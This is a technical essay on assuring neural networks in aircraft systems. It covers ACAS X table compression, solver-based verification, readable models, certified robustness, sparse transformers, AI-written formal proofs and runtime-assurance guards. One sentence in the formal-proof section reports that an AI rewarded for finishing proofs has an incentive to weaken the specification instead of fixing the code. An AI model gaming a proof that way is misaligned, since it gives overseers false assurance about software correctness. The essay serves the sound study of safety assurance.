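Christensen and colleagues compressed prototypes much smaller than the full ACAS X system, but they compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table for the full system would need. A plain table with one byte per grid point could hold every advisory in about 2 MiB for the horizontal prototype and about 35 MiB for the vertical one, and both tables would be smaller than the safety nets.

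The safety nets compare better with a table that keeps a four-byte score for every advisory, which would need about 41 MiB for the horizontal system and 1.2 GiB for the vertical one. But the safety nets don't keep accurate scores either, because Christensen and colleagues trained the networks only to pick the best advisory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the corrections would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the plain table. The horizontal system would still be larger than its plain table, since its networks alone take up more than 2 MiB.

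Julian and colleagues kept the scores because the system needs them for two tasks, which it couldn't do if it stored only the winning advisory. When several aircraft are nearby, it combines the scores for each one to find the best advice overall. When its sensors are uncertain, it averages the scores over several possible positions.

The prototypes also leave out much of the real problem. In the horizontal prototype, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion points per horizontal network and 130 million per vertical one. If the horizontal networks still got 99.65% of those points right, which is optimistic for a harder task, each would need about 4.2 million corrections. In a compact format that Christensen and colleagues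 suggest, each correction takes 13 bytes, so 40 networks would need about 2.2 GB. That is roughly the size of the original table, which was too big. They note that further compression is possible, but they haven't tried it.

Boniol and colleagues compressed the much larger ACAS Xu tables exactly, without a network. They used binary decision diagrams, which are like flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the input. The program stores identical parts of the flowchart only once, and there are many of them because neighbouring encounters usually call for the same advice. Each of the five horizontal tables covers about 90 million states, and the diagrams reduced each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB. Boniol and colleagues then checked the finished program against every entry. On four small onboard computers, it also answered faster on average than the networks did. Like the safety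 nets, the program keeps only the final advisory, so it can deal with only one intruder at a time.

ACAS X therefore shows that engineers can check a small network completely, but it is weak evidence that they need one. For a single-intruder system, they would have good reason to prefer the diagrams.

### Between the grid points

The grid is coarse in places. Its bearings are 9 degrees apart, so neighbouring points at a distance of 40,000 feet are more than a mile apart, and the next distance on the grid is 48,000 feet. The safety net guarantees that an aircraft between these points will get the table's advice for the nearest one, but that may not be the best advice for the aircraft's actual position.

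This is no worse than the table that Julian and colleagues started from, which also used the nearest point. But rounding the inputs gives up the smooth behaviour between points that they thought had made their networks slightly safer. To keep that behaviour and still have a guarantee, engineers have to prove that the guarantee holds for all the inputs between the points, which are too many to test one by one.

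A verifier based on a solver can do this. Given a network and a property, it searches for an input that breaks the property, and if there is none, it proves so. Take the three-neuron altitude alert that trained without examples of low flight, and the property that it must sound at every deviation from 200 to 2,000 feet below the selected altitude. The input *d* then lies between −20 and −2. Throughout that range the first neuron gives zero and the second simply gives −*d*, so the calculation becomes:

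```
faulty network:   score = 1*0 + 0*(-d) - 2 = -2
correct network:  score = 1*0 + 1*(-d) - 2 = -d - 2
```

The faulty network's score is always negative, so the alert never sounds, and the verifier can return any value in the range as a counterexample. The correct network's score is zero or more for every *d* up to −2, which proves the property for 237 feet and every fraction of a foot without any testing. The faulty network had passed full MC/DC, so verification improves on coverage, but someone has to state the property first.

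The example is easy because each neuron is either on or off across the whole range. If a neuron could be either, the verifier might have to check both cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers avoid most of this work by first calculating rough limits on each neuron's input. If a neuron's input can't change sign, the verifier doesn't have to check both cases, and sometimes the limits alone settle the whole question. But Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as networks grow.

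Reluplex, released in 2017, was the first solver of this type built for deep networks. Its developers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons each. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used solvers to build the first safety net. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the team fixed both aircraft's speeds and set the time to lost separation to zero, then divided the remaining encounters into 304,000 boxes with grid values as their edges. For each box, they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. They ran a fast, approximate tool first, then used Reluplex and another solver on the boxes it couldn't decide. Wherever the proof failed, they stored the table's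 entries for that box.

That guarantee covers every point inside the boxes, so it is stronger than Christensen and colleagues' guarantee. But it applies to only a small part of the encounters, and the networks were much larger, at 122 MB and 218 MB for the two best designs. The stored entries took up less than 0.2 MB.

### What solvers can prove now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a yearly competition between verifiers, covering 13 tools. Each question gives the tools a network, a property to check and a time limit. On the ACAS Xu networks, which once took Reluplex days to check, three tools answered all 186 questions under a limit of less than two minutes per question.

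The table gives the results of the best tool on a selection of benchmarks. "Disproved" means that the tool found a counterexample.

| Network's task | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
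| Classifying small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 |
| Classifying larger photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The last two rows show that these methods can now answer some questions about networks with more than a few thousand neurons, which Levy and Perl give as the practical limit. But the questions about photographs are very narrow. Each is about whether the network's answer for one picture stays the same when the pixels change slightly, and for the largest network some questions allow only a single pixel to change. With such small changes, nearly all the neurons stay on or stay off, so the verifier has few separate cases to check. In another benchmark, about a robot's camera, some proofs cover movements of only a hundredth of a millimetre.

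The difficulty therefore depends on both the size of the network and the range of inputs the question covers. The ACAS Xu questions cover large regions of possible encounters, but the networks are tiny. Nobody in the competition proved anything comparably broad about a network with 138 million parameters.

Counting the inputs that break a property is harder still, and engineers would need that count to estimate a failure rate. Levy and Perl report that exact counts took hours for the ACAS Xu networks, and the program hadn't finished after 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

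Collins Aerospace's benchmark on aircraft parts is probably the best guide to where solvers will be useful. Its networks take several hundred sensor measurements as input, far too many to check with a grid, yet seven tools solved every problem in the benchmark. Engineers could write down the properties to check without a complete table of right answers. One type requires the predicted life of a part to fall within an expected range when the measurements fall within given ranges.

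Verifiers can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, made one such error, on a benchmark in which researchers had hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which an AI coding agent wrote in two months, made none. Under the rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a mistaken proof could go unnoticed. The organisers want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be much better evidence for a regulator.

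Many verifiers also treat computer arithmetic as exact, but rounding can make a real network's score vary slightly with the order of addition. A proof with a comfortable margin will still hold, while one with a very small margin may not apply to the network in the aircraft.

### When the table is wrong

Checking a network against a table is verification, and it can't show that the table gives good advice. A safety net built from a mistaken table would reproduce the mistake. Boniol and colleagues ran the ten Reluplex properties on the exact ACAS Xu tables. Four of them failed on at least one of the five tables, including some that researchers had proved for particular networks. Either those properties don't describe good advice in every encounter or the tables contain mistakes, and Boniol and colleagues leave open which is true.

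Even so, ACAS X is an unusually favourable case. Its designers had a model of how aircraft move and a way to calculate the best action in each state, so they had a full specification, in the form of a table, before they had a network. The network compresses that table and never needs to generalise to situations outside it, whereas most learned systems exist because nobody has such a table.

### Why the method does not extend to vision

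The runway network in the study by Paul and colleagues takes an image of only 8 by 16 pixels. If each of its 128 pixels can have 256 shades of grey, there are 256^128 possible images.

| System | Possible inputs |
|---|---|
| Altitude alert, in whole feet from 2,000 below to 2,000 above | 4,001 |
| Horizontal prototype | 2.2 million |
| Vertical prototype | 36 million |
| The five full horizontal tables | 450 million |
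| Image of 8 by 16 pixels, black and white only | about 3 × 10^38 |
| Image of 8 by 16 pixels, 256 greys | about 2 × 10^308 |
| Colour image of 32 by 32 pixels | about 10^7398 |

At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured, one processor could check the whole vertical grid in about half an hour. A computer checking a billion images a second would need about 10 billion trillion years to check the black-and-white images alone.

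Nearly all of these images are meaningless speckle that no camera would produce. Checking only the realistic ones would require a list of them, which nobody can make, and the right answer for each.

A solver can check infinitely many inputs at once, so it doesn't need a list of them, but it does need a mathematical description of the inputs that a property covers. An engineer can describe every encounter in which the other aircraft is closer than 5,000 feet, since distance is one of the inputs. No one knows how to write a condition on pixel values that picks out every image with a pedestrian in it, so the photograph benchmarks start from a single picture and allow only small changes. A proof that a detector's answer is stable under small changes to one picture of a man in a dark coat does not cover a different picture of the same man.

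One way around this is to have a second network generate the images. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark based on a system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The researchers who built it trained an image generator that takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. They then joined the generator to the steering network, so the combined network has four inputs instead of one for each pixel. Nine tools resolved all 60 properties to be checked, proving 59 and disproving one.

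These proofs cover whole ranges of positions and headings, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to know. But they apply only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on photographs without worn paint, it may never produce a worn centreline, and the steering network could fail on a real one without contradicting any of the proofs.

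## What restricted models cost in performance

Engineers can prove how a small network will behave across a whole range of inputs, but most useful networks are larger. They can restrict larger models in other ways, for example by choosing a structure that people can read. The main objection is that restricted models perform worse. How much worse they perform depends on the restriction and, even more, on the kind of data.

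| Restriction | What it restores | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Additive models, decision trees and rule lists | Traceability, because each part has a meaning people can check | Often close to zero on spreadsheet-like data, but usually high on images and language |
| Monotone networks and networks with bounded sensitivity | Verification, because one test covers a range of inputs | Depends on whether the built-in rule is true |
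| Training for robustness | Verification of small changes around a tested input | About 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on small photographs |
| Language models with most weights at zero | Traceability from behaviour to individual weights | 100 to 1,000 times more computing |
| Ordinary software that an AI writes and proves correct | All the principles, because the product isn't learned | Someone has to supply a specification |

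### Additive models, trees and rule lists

Tabular data is arranged like a spreadsheet, for example with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. An additive model gives each column its own curve and adds up the results. A simple one for pneumonia patients might look like this:

```
risk = age_points(age) + pressure_points(blood_pressure) + asthma_points(asthma)
```

A doctor can plot each term and check whether it makes sense. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and a rule list is a short chain of "if" statements. With any of these models, engineers can link each part to a reason and easily spot any part that has none, like the leftover landing-gear branch in the altitude alert.

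*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 tabular datasets. It scores each model by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A readable additive model, the explainable boosting machine, had the best average, at 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine too many decision trees for anyone to read, scored 0.9174 and 0.9168. The additive model's lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, the averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001, or one more correctly ordered pair in every 1,000. Two shorter readable models trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014, so making a model very short reduced performance more than making it readable did.

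*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks are generally best where data is plentiful, but that combined decision trees generally beat them on tabular data. The trees are therefore the stronger competitors to readable models on such data. Readable models do take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tests 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets, finds that the ones designed to produce sparse models take much longer to train. The extra training time is a minor drawback for a safety-critical product.

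### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for restricting models in this way. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued roughly as follows:

1. When data has meaningful columns, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones.
2. People try to make a complex model acceptable by building a second model to explain it. The explanation can't be completely faithful, or it could replace the original. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the cases.
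3. People who can read a model find mistakes in the data, and correcting them makes the next version more accurate.
4. So for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an unreadable model if a readable one performs equally well.

She supports the third step with her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the methods differed by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the models, finding false assumptions and reprocessing the data.

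Her main example for the first step is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. In data from one Florida county, a training program produced a rule list that was about as accurate:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:             predict arrest within 2 years
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences: predict arrest within 2 years
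else if more than 3 prior offences:          predict arrest within 2 years
else:                                        predict no arrest
```

Although this model came from data, engineers could trace and test it like any other code. A judge can also see that it uses sex as an input and can object to that. The long form is also easier to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake.

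The comparison shows that courts didn't need a complicated secret score, but it doesn't show that a rule list can match a good neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as readable ones, which is better evidence for her claim.

A well-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. One readable model contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent those patients home.

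A neural network was the most accurate model in that project, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same asthma pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, and his colleagues trained an additive model for the same problem. It also learned the asthma pattern, but doctors could correct it by changing a single term.

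Tests on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those records contain the same pattern. The altitude alert trained without examples of low flight passed its tests for a similar reason.

### Replies to Rudin

People can read a model and still miss its faults. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but a false rule that sounded plausible might have gone unnoticed. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people used a model to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. So a readable model still needs testing, and its reviewers need to know the subject.

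The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, provided that trials show they work. He thinks doctors should judge AI the same way. This is a good argument for proper trials, but developers often test a model only on old records, whereas a drug trial shows what happens when doctors use the drug. A comparable trial of the pneumonia model could have revealed the asthma fault, though perhaps only after patients had died.

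Rudin's proposal also does little to settle the hardest cases. She acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and her rule applies only if an equally accurate readable model exists. A maker of pedestrian detectors could therefore accept the rule and keep using an unreadable model. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes task that needs a fully unreadable model, but she lets the meaning of "interpretable" vary with the task, which makes her claim hard to disprove.

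For tabular data, her position seems right. Engineers should have to try a readable model first and report how it compares, as her weaker proposal requires. If they then preferred an unreadable one, a regulator could examine the measured difference behind their choice.

### Building a known rule into a network

Engineers can sometimes guarantee one useful property without making the whole network readable. In a monotone network, the output can only move in one direction as a chosen input increases. For the altitude alert, the score should never fall as the aircraft moves further from the selected altitude. Engineers can ensure this by forbidding negative values for two of the weights:

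```
score = v1*max(0, d) + v2*max(0, -d) + c,   with v1 >= 0 and v2 >= 0
```

If this alert sounds at 200 feet below, it must also sound at every greater deviation below, and if it is silent at 199 feet, it must be silent at every smaller deviation. The four tests at 199 and 200 feet, above and below, therefore show how it behaves at every deviation except those between 199 and 200 feet. The faulty network with a *v2* of zero still satisfies the restriction, but it fails the test at 200 feet below.

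Engineers can also limit how much a network's output changes when its input changes. Suppose they let the alert's score change by at most 1 per 100 feet and test it every 20 feet. Every deviation is then within 10 feet of a test, so its score is within 0.1 of a measured score. If the score at a test is 0.3, the alert is guaranteed to sound for every deviation within 10 feet of it. Near the 200-foot limit, where scores are close to zero, the tests must be closer together.

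In a network with many layers, engineers can get such a bound by preventing each layer from magnifying differences. A difference of 0.001 in the input then stays at 0.001 or less, however many layers it passes through. But the network also can't respond sharply to a small change that matters, such as a few distant pixels that show a child stepping into the road.

How much a monotone restriction reduces performance depends on whether the rule it imposes is true. If a greater deviation is always at least as dangerous as a smaller one, the restriction excludes only networks that get this wrong. But in an image, making one pixel brighter might raise or lower the likelihood that the image shows a pedestrian, so there is no useful monotone rule to impose.

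Measured accuracy can also be misleading, because a model that is less accurate on flawed data can work better in practice. Suppose the developers of the pneumonia network had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk. The network would have been safer to use, but it would have fitted the hospital's records less well, because asthma patients in those records died less often.

### Certified robustness on photographs

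For images, the best measurements concern networks trained to resist small disturbances. During training, developers alter each picture in the most damaging way they can find within a set limit and teach the network to answer correctly anyway. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, which people can barely see.

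*VanillaBench* (2026) compares networks trained this way with ordinary ones. The best ordinary networks get about 99.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, and the robust ones get 82–94%. This means the best ordinary networks make about six mistakes per 1,000 pictures, compared with about 60 for the best robust network. Some of this gap reflects different designs, but robust networks still score 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same design.

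When attackers may alter the pictures, the robust networks get 27–64% right. These figures come from trying attacks, so a stronger attack might lower them. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which a verifier proves that no change within the limit can produce a wrong answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, since a picture that can be successfully attacked can't be certified. So no verifier could certify any of these networks on more than 64% of pictures at this limit.

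Other work uses smoothing, in which the program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and chooses the most common answer. The results depend greatly on how researchers measure the size of a change to the picture.

- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) limits the sum of all the changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from about 84% to 76% as the limit rises from 0.5 to 3. An attacker could use that whole budget on three colour values, but if it were spread evenly over the picture, each value would change by only a quarter of a step.
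- *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. At a limit of 2, which allows about 9 steps everywhere at once, certified accuracy is 12.5%.

The loss of accuracy is smaller for smaller disturbances. *VanillaBench* finds that some robust networks match ordinary ones at a limit of 0.5 on the second measure, or about 2 steps everywhere. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also reports better certified accuracy than earlier methods with no loss on unaltered pictures, but the comparison is with other certified networks, which had already lost some accuracy.

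Accepting ten times as many ordinary mistakes in exchange for a certificate would be a poor choice for a pedestrian detector in normal traffic. It makes more sense where somebody may tamper with the input, but even then the certificates cover only small changes to known images.

### Language models with most weights at zero

Readable language models are a recent development. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that OpenAI researchers trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow.

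They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another recorded whether they were single or double, and a later part copied the answer to the end. Removing only the parts in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model used them.

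Another circuit controlled whether the model closed a Python list with one bracket or two. It measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This was one failure on one simple task, whereas engineers would need to predict nearly all of a network's failures in this way to assure it.

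*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further, finding that people can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, which they can't do in ordinary models. Since the zero weights need no explanation, this would come closer to the line-by-line traceability of DO-178C than anything available for a normal language model.

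Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the ability of the best ordinary ones.

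They suggest using less compute by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two, to study one important behaviour such as deception. In an early test, they changed the "quote type" signal in a sparse model and translated the change into an ordinary model, which then became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A second test worked less well. An engineer who relied on this method would also have to show that the translation was accurate.

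### Ordinary software that an AI writes and proves

Engineers can also use AI during development and leave it out of the product. An AI system writes conventional code and a mathematical proof that the code has some property, and a small separate program checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the AI doesn't need to be reliable, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. ISO/IEC classifies this as a Level B use. The finished code can go through DO-178C like any other code.

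Until recently, proofs of this kind took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 MB. The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs during the work.

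These proofs assume a model of the computer, here a RISC-V processor that runs one thread at a time, so they don't cover faulty hardware or programs that do several things at once. More importantly, a program can run without crashing and still be wrong. If a programmer forgets to drop the sign in the altitude alert, the code doesn't crash, but it never warns the crew that they are too low. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

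To rule out the missing sign, someone has to specify that the alert sounds exactly when the two altitudes differ by 200 feet or more. An AI can write specifications, but it may get them wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that was given the false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI's formal version treated *x* as a whole number, and no whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Similarly, an AI could prove that the alert sounds whenever the deviation is both above 200 feet and below 100, and the proof would hold for any program.

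Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI system's formal statements passed basic automated checks, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. They also warn that an AI rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of fixing the code.

Even a well-made proof covers only part of a system. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes an overnight experiment in which Claude searched for bugs in a file-compression program with a proof of correctness. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the program's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, but Claude found two bugs outside the proof. One let an attacker stop the program from working, because nobody had written a requirement to prevent it. The other was in supporting software that the proof assumed was correct.

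Keles (2026) therefore argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and state which properties they have proved and what they still have to trust. A safety case needs the same information. Engineers can do much of verification by proof, but they still have to do validation, which includes deciding whether 200 feet is the right limit.

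Engineers can sometimes use an existing program or table as the specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows Python's rules. The interpreter agreed with the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The collision-avoidance tables could also serve as a specification. Nobody has such a reference for pedestrians, so an AI that wrote a conventional pedestrian detector would have no complete specification to prove it against.

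## Guarding a learned component with an assured one

Even when engineers can't specify everything a network should do, they can often specify what it must never cause. Nobody can list the right output for every camera image of a taxiway, but an aircraft that steers by those images must stay on the pavement, and ordinary software with a GPS receiver can check that it does. Runtime assurance, which guards a network while it operates, relies on this difference.

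A guard helps only if checking the learned component's output is easier than producing it. A guard for the three-neuron altitude alert would have to compare the deviation with 200 feet, which is all the alert does, so engineers could use the guard alone.

### The parts of a guarded system

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the "simplex architecture", a term Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. In a 2001 version for aerospace, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, highly assured one protects it. The standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard for applying the idea to unmanned aircraft, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes five parts. The right-hand column illustrates each.

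| Part | What it does | In an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job in normal operation, without conventional assurance | A network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other assured parts use it | Software rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees |
| Safety monitor | Looks for dangerous behaviour and decides which part has control | Software compares the GPS position with the edge of the taxiway |
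| Switch | Passes on exactly one command at a time | Software forwards either the normal command or the brake command |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe when the complex function misbehaves | A simple controller applies the brakes |

The complex function can be a human as well as a neural network. In ASTM's first example, it is a pilot, guarded by a system that the US Air Force has installed on F-16 fighters. When a crash into the ground is imminent, an autopilot takes over, steers the aircraft away, and hands control back to the pilot.

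The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work, so ASTM uses two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and crossing the inner one triggers the recovery. As an illustration, suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline but is veering away from it at 5 degrees. It is moving at 10 metres per second, the monitor takes a second to react, and the brakes reduce the speed by 2 metres per second every second. The aircraft then travels 35 metres before it stops, and drifts about 3 metres sideways. If the GPS position may be wrong by a metre, the monitor has to act at 4 metres from the centreline. At half the speed, the aircraft would drift only about 1 metre, so the monitor could wait until 6 metres.

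A monitor that acts early will sometimes stop an aircraft that was in no danger. ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth.

A guard must also have a safe action to trigger. ASTM defines a guard's coverage as the conditions in which a monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can handle it, and requires designers to keep the system within those conditions. An aircraft can brake on a taxiway but can't stop in the air, so a landing system needs a different recovery, such as climbing away for another attempt.

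Developers are still adopting the standard. Logan (2025), writing for the company Shield AI, describes an internal project to build a guard for its autonomous-flight software that has several monitors and follows the standard's 2021 edition.

### A taxiing network under several monitors

Boeing has developed an experimental system in which a neural network estimates an aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers. Without a guard, such a system can fail badly. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) simulated a taxiing controller from many starting positions. Some runs took the aircraft off the runway, and the network caused the most problems near the runway's edges.

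Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how Collins Aerospace put a taxiing network under a guard based on F3269. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor calculates it from the aircraft's measured velocity, and is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and can correct the GPS estimate.
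- The inertial monitor calculates it from measured acceleration, and serves as a last resort.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Another component then chooses between "normal", "slow" and "halt", based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, but the system uses it only to decide when normal taxiing can resume.

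To test the guard, the team deliberately trained two versions of the network badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and the other was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe both times. These tests show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it fails. The fault was also an easy one for the guard to handle, since afternoon shadows don't affect GPS. Camera glare without GPS would be a harder test, because the glare could mislead both the network and the vision monitor.

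Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested a different guard on Boeing's network. They looked for patterns in the network's neurons that tended to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and rejected any image that produced such a pattern. On 11,108 test images, the network correctly classified the heading as straight, left or right 70% of the time. The guard accepted 82% of the images, and the network was correct on 76% of those. They calculated that the guard made the whole system less likely to leave the taxiway.

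By their counts, the network got 3,333 headings wrong. The guard rejected 1,143 of those images and accepted the other 2,190. It also rejected 840 images whose headings were right. Some of the missed errors may have been small ones near the border between two classes, which the guard wasn't designed to catch. But the guard is much weaker than a GPS check, and it depends on the same network it is supposed to guard.

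In their model, the system can also take another picture whenever the guard rejects one, and it aborts only after several rejections in a row. If each picture independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, ten in a row should happen about three times in 100 million. But pictures taken in quick succession show almost the same scene, so a shadow that spoils the first will probably spoil the next nine.

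### Why the failure rates do not simply multiply

Wrongly assuming that a network and its guard fail independently can make the guard look much better than it is. Suppose a network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and engineers estimate that its guard misses one failure in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous failure gets past the guard once in 10 million hours. But if 1% of the network's failures also defeat the guard, this happens once in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times as often.

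```
independent:        1/1,000 * 1/10,000            = 1 in 10,000,000 hours
1% defeat both:     1/1,000 * (1/100 + 1/10,000)  = about 1 in 100,000 hours
```

In the FAA's table, the first figure meets the bound for hazardous failures, but the second meets only the bound for major ones. A guard ten times better at catching the failures that are not shared would hardly change the second figure, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared failures.

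To reach the first figure, engineers would have to show that the shared proportion is far below 1%. Even to be 95% confident that it is below one in 10,000, they would need to observe about 30,000 network failures without the guard failing in any of them. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours. They could save time by provoking failures, but only of the kinds they have thought of. Showing that the proportion is below 1% would take about 300 failures, or 300,000 hours, which a large fleet could accumulate. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's view that engineers can feasibly validate modest confidence in independence, but not independence itself.

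Engineers have a physical reason to expect a GPS monitor and a camera network to fail differently, but much less reason to expect this of two networks that learned from similar data. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members, but they say it is hard to show how much more reliable a particular combination is. They see no strong reason to believe that the members fail independently, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret.

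Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a San Francisco accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi then dragged the victim for several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. If such cases are missing from the training data too, a second network with a different design has no obvious advantage. Similarly, two networks for taxiing aircraft that were trained only on morning images could easily fail together in the afternoon.

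### Guards that need to see

The taxiing guard works because GPS, a map and simple image processing can locate the runway. In a later Collins demonstration of collision avoidance, which Cofer described in 2023, one aircraft received the other's position by radio. A network and a conventional backup each planned a way around the other aircraft, and the guard predicted where both aircraft would go and chose between the plans. The guard could therefore check the network's plan without recognising anything in an image, even when the team used a deliberately defective network.

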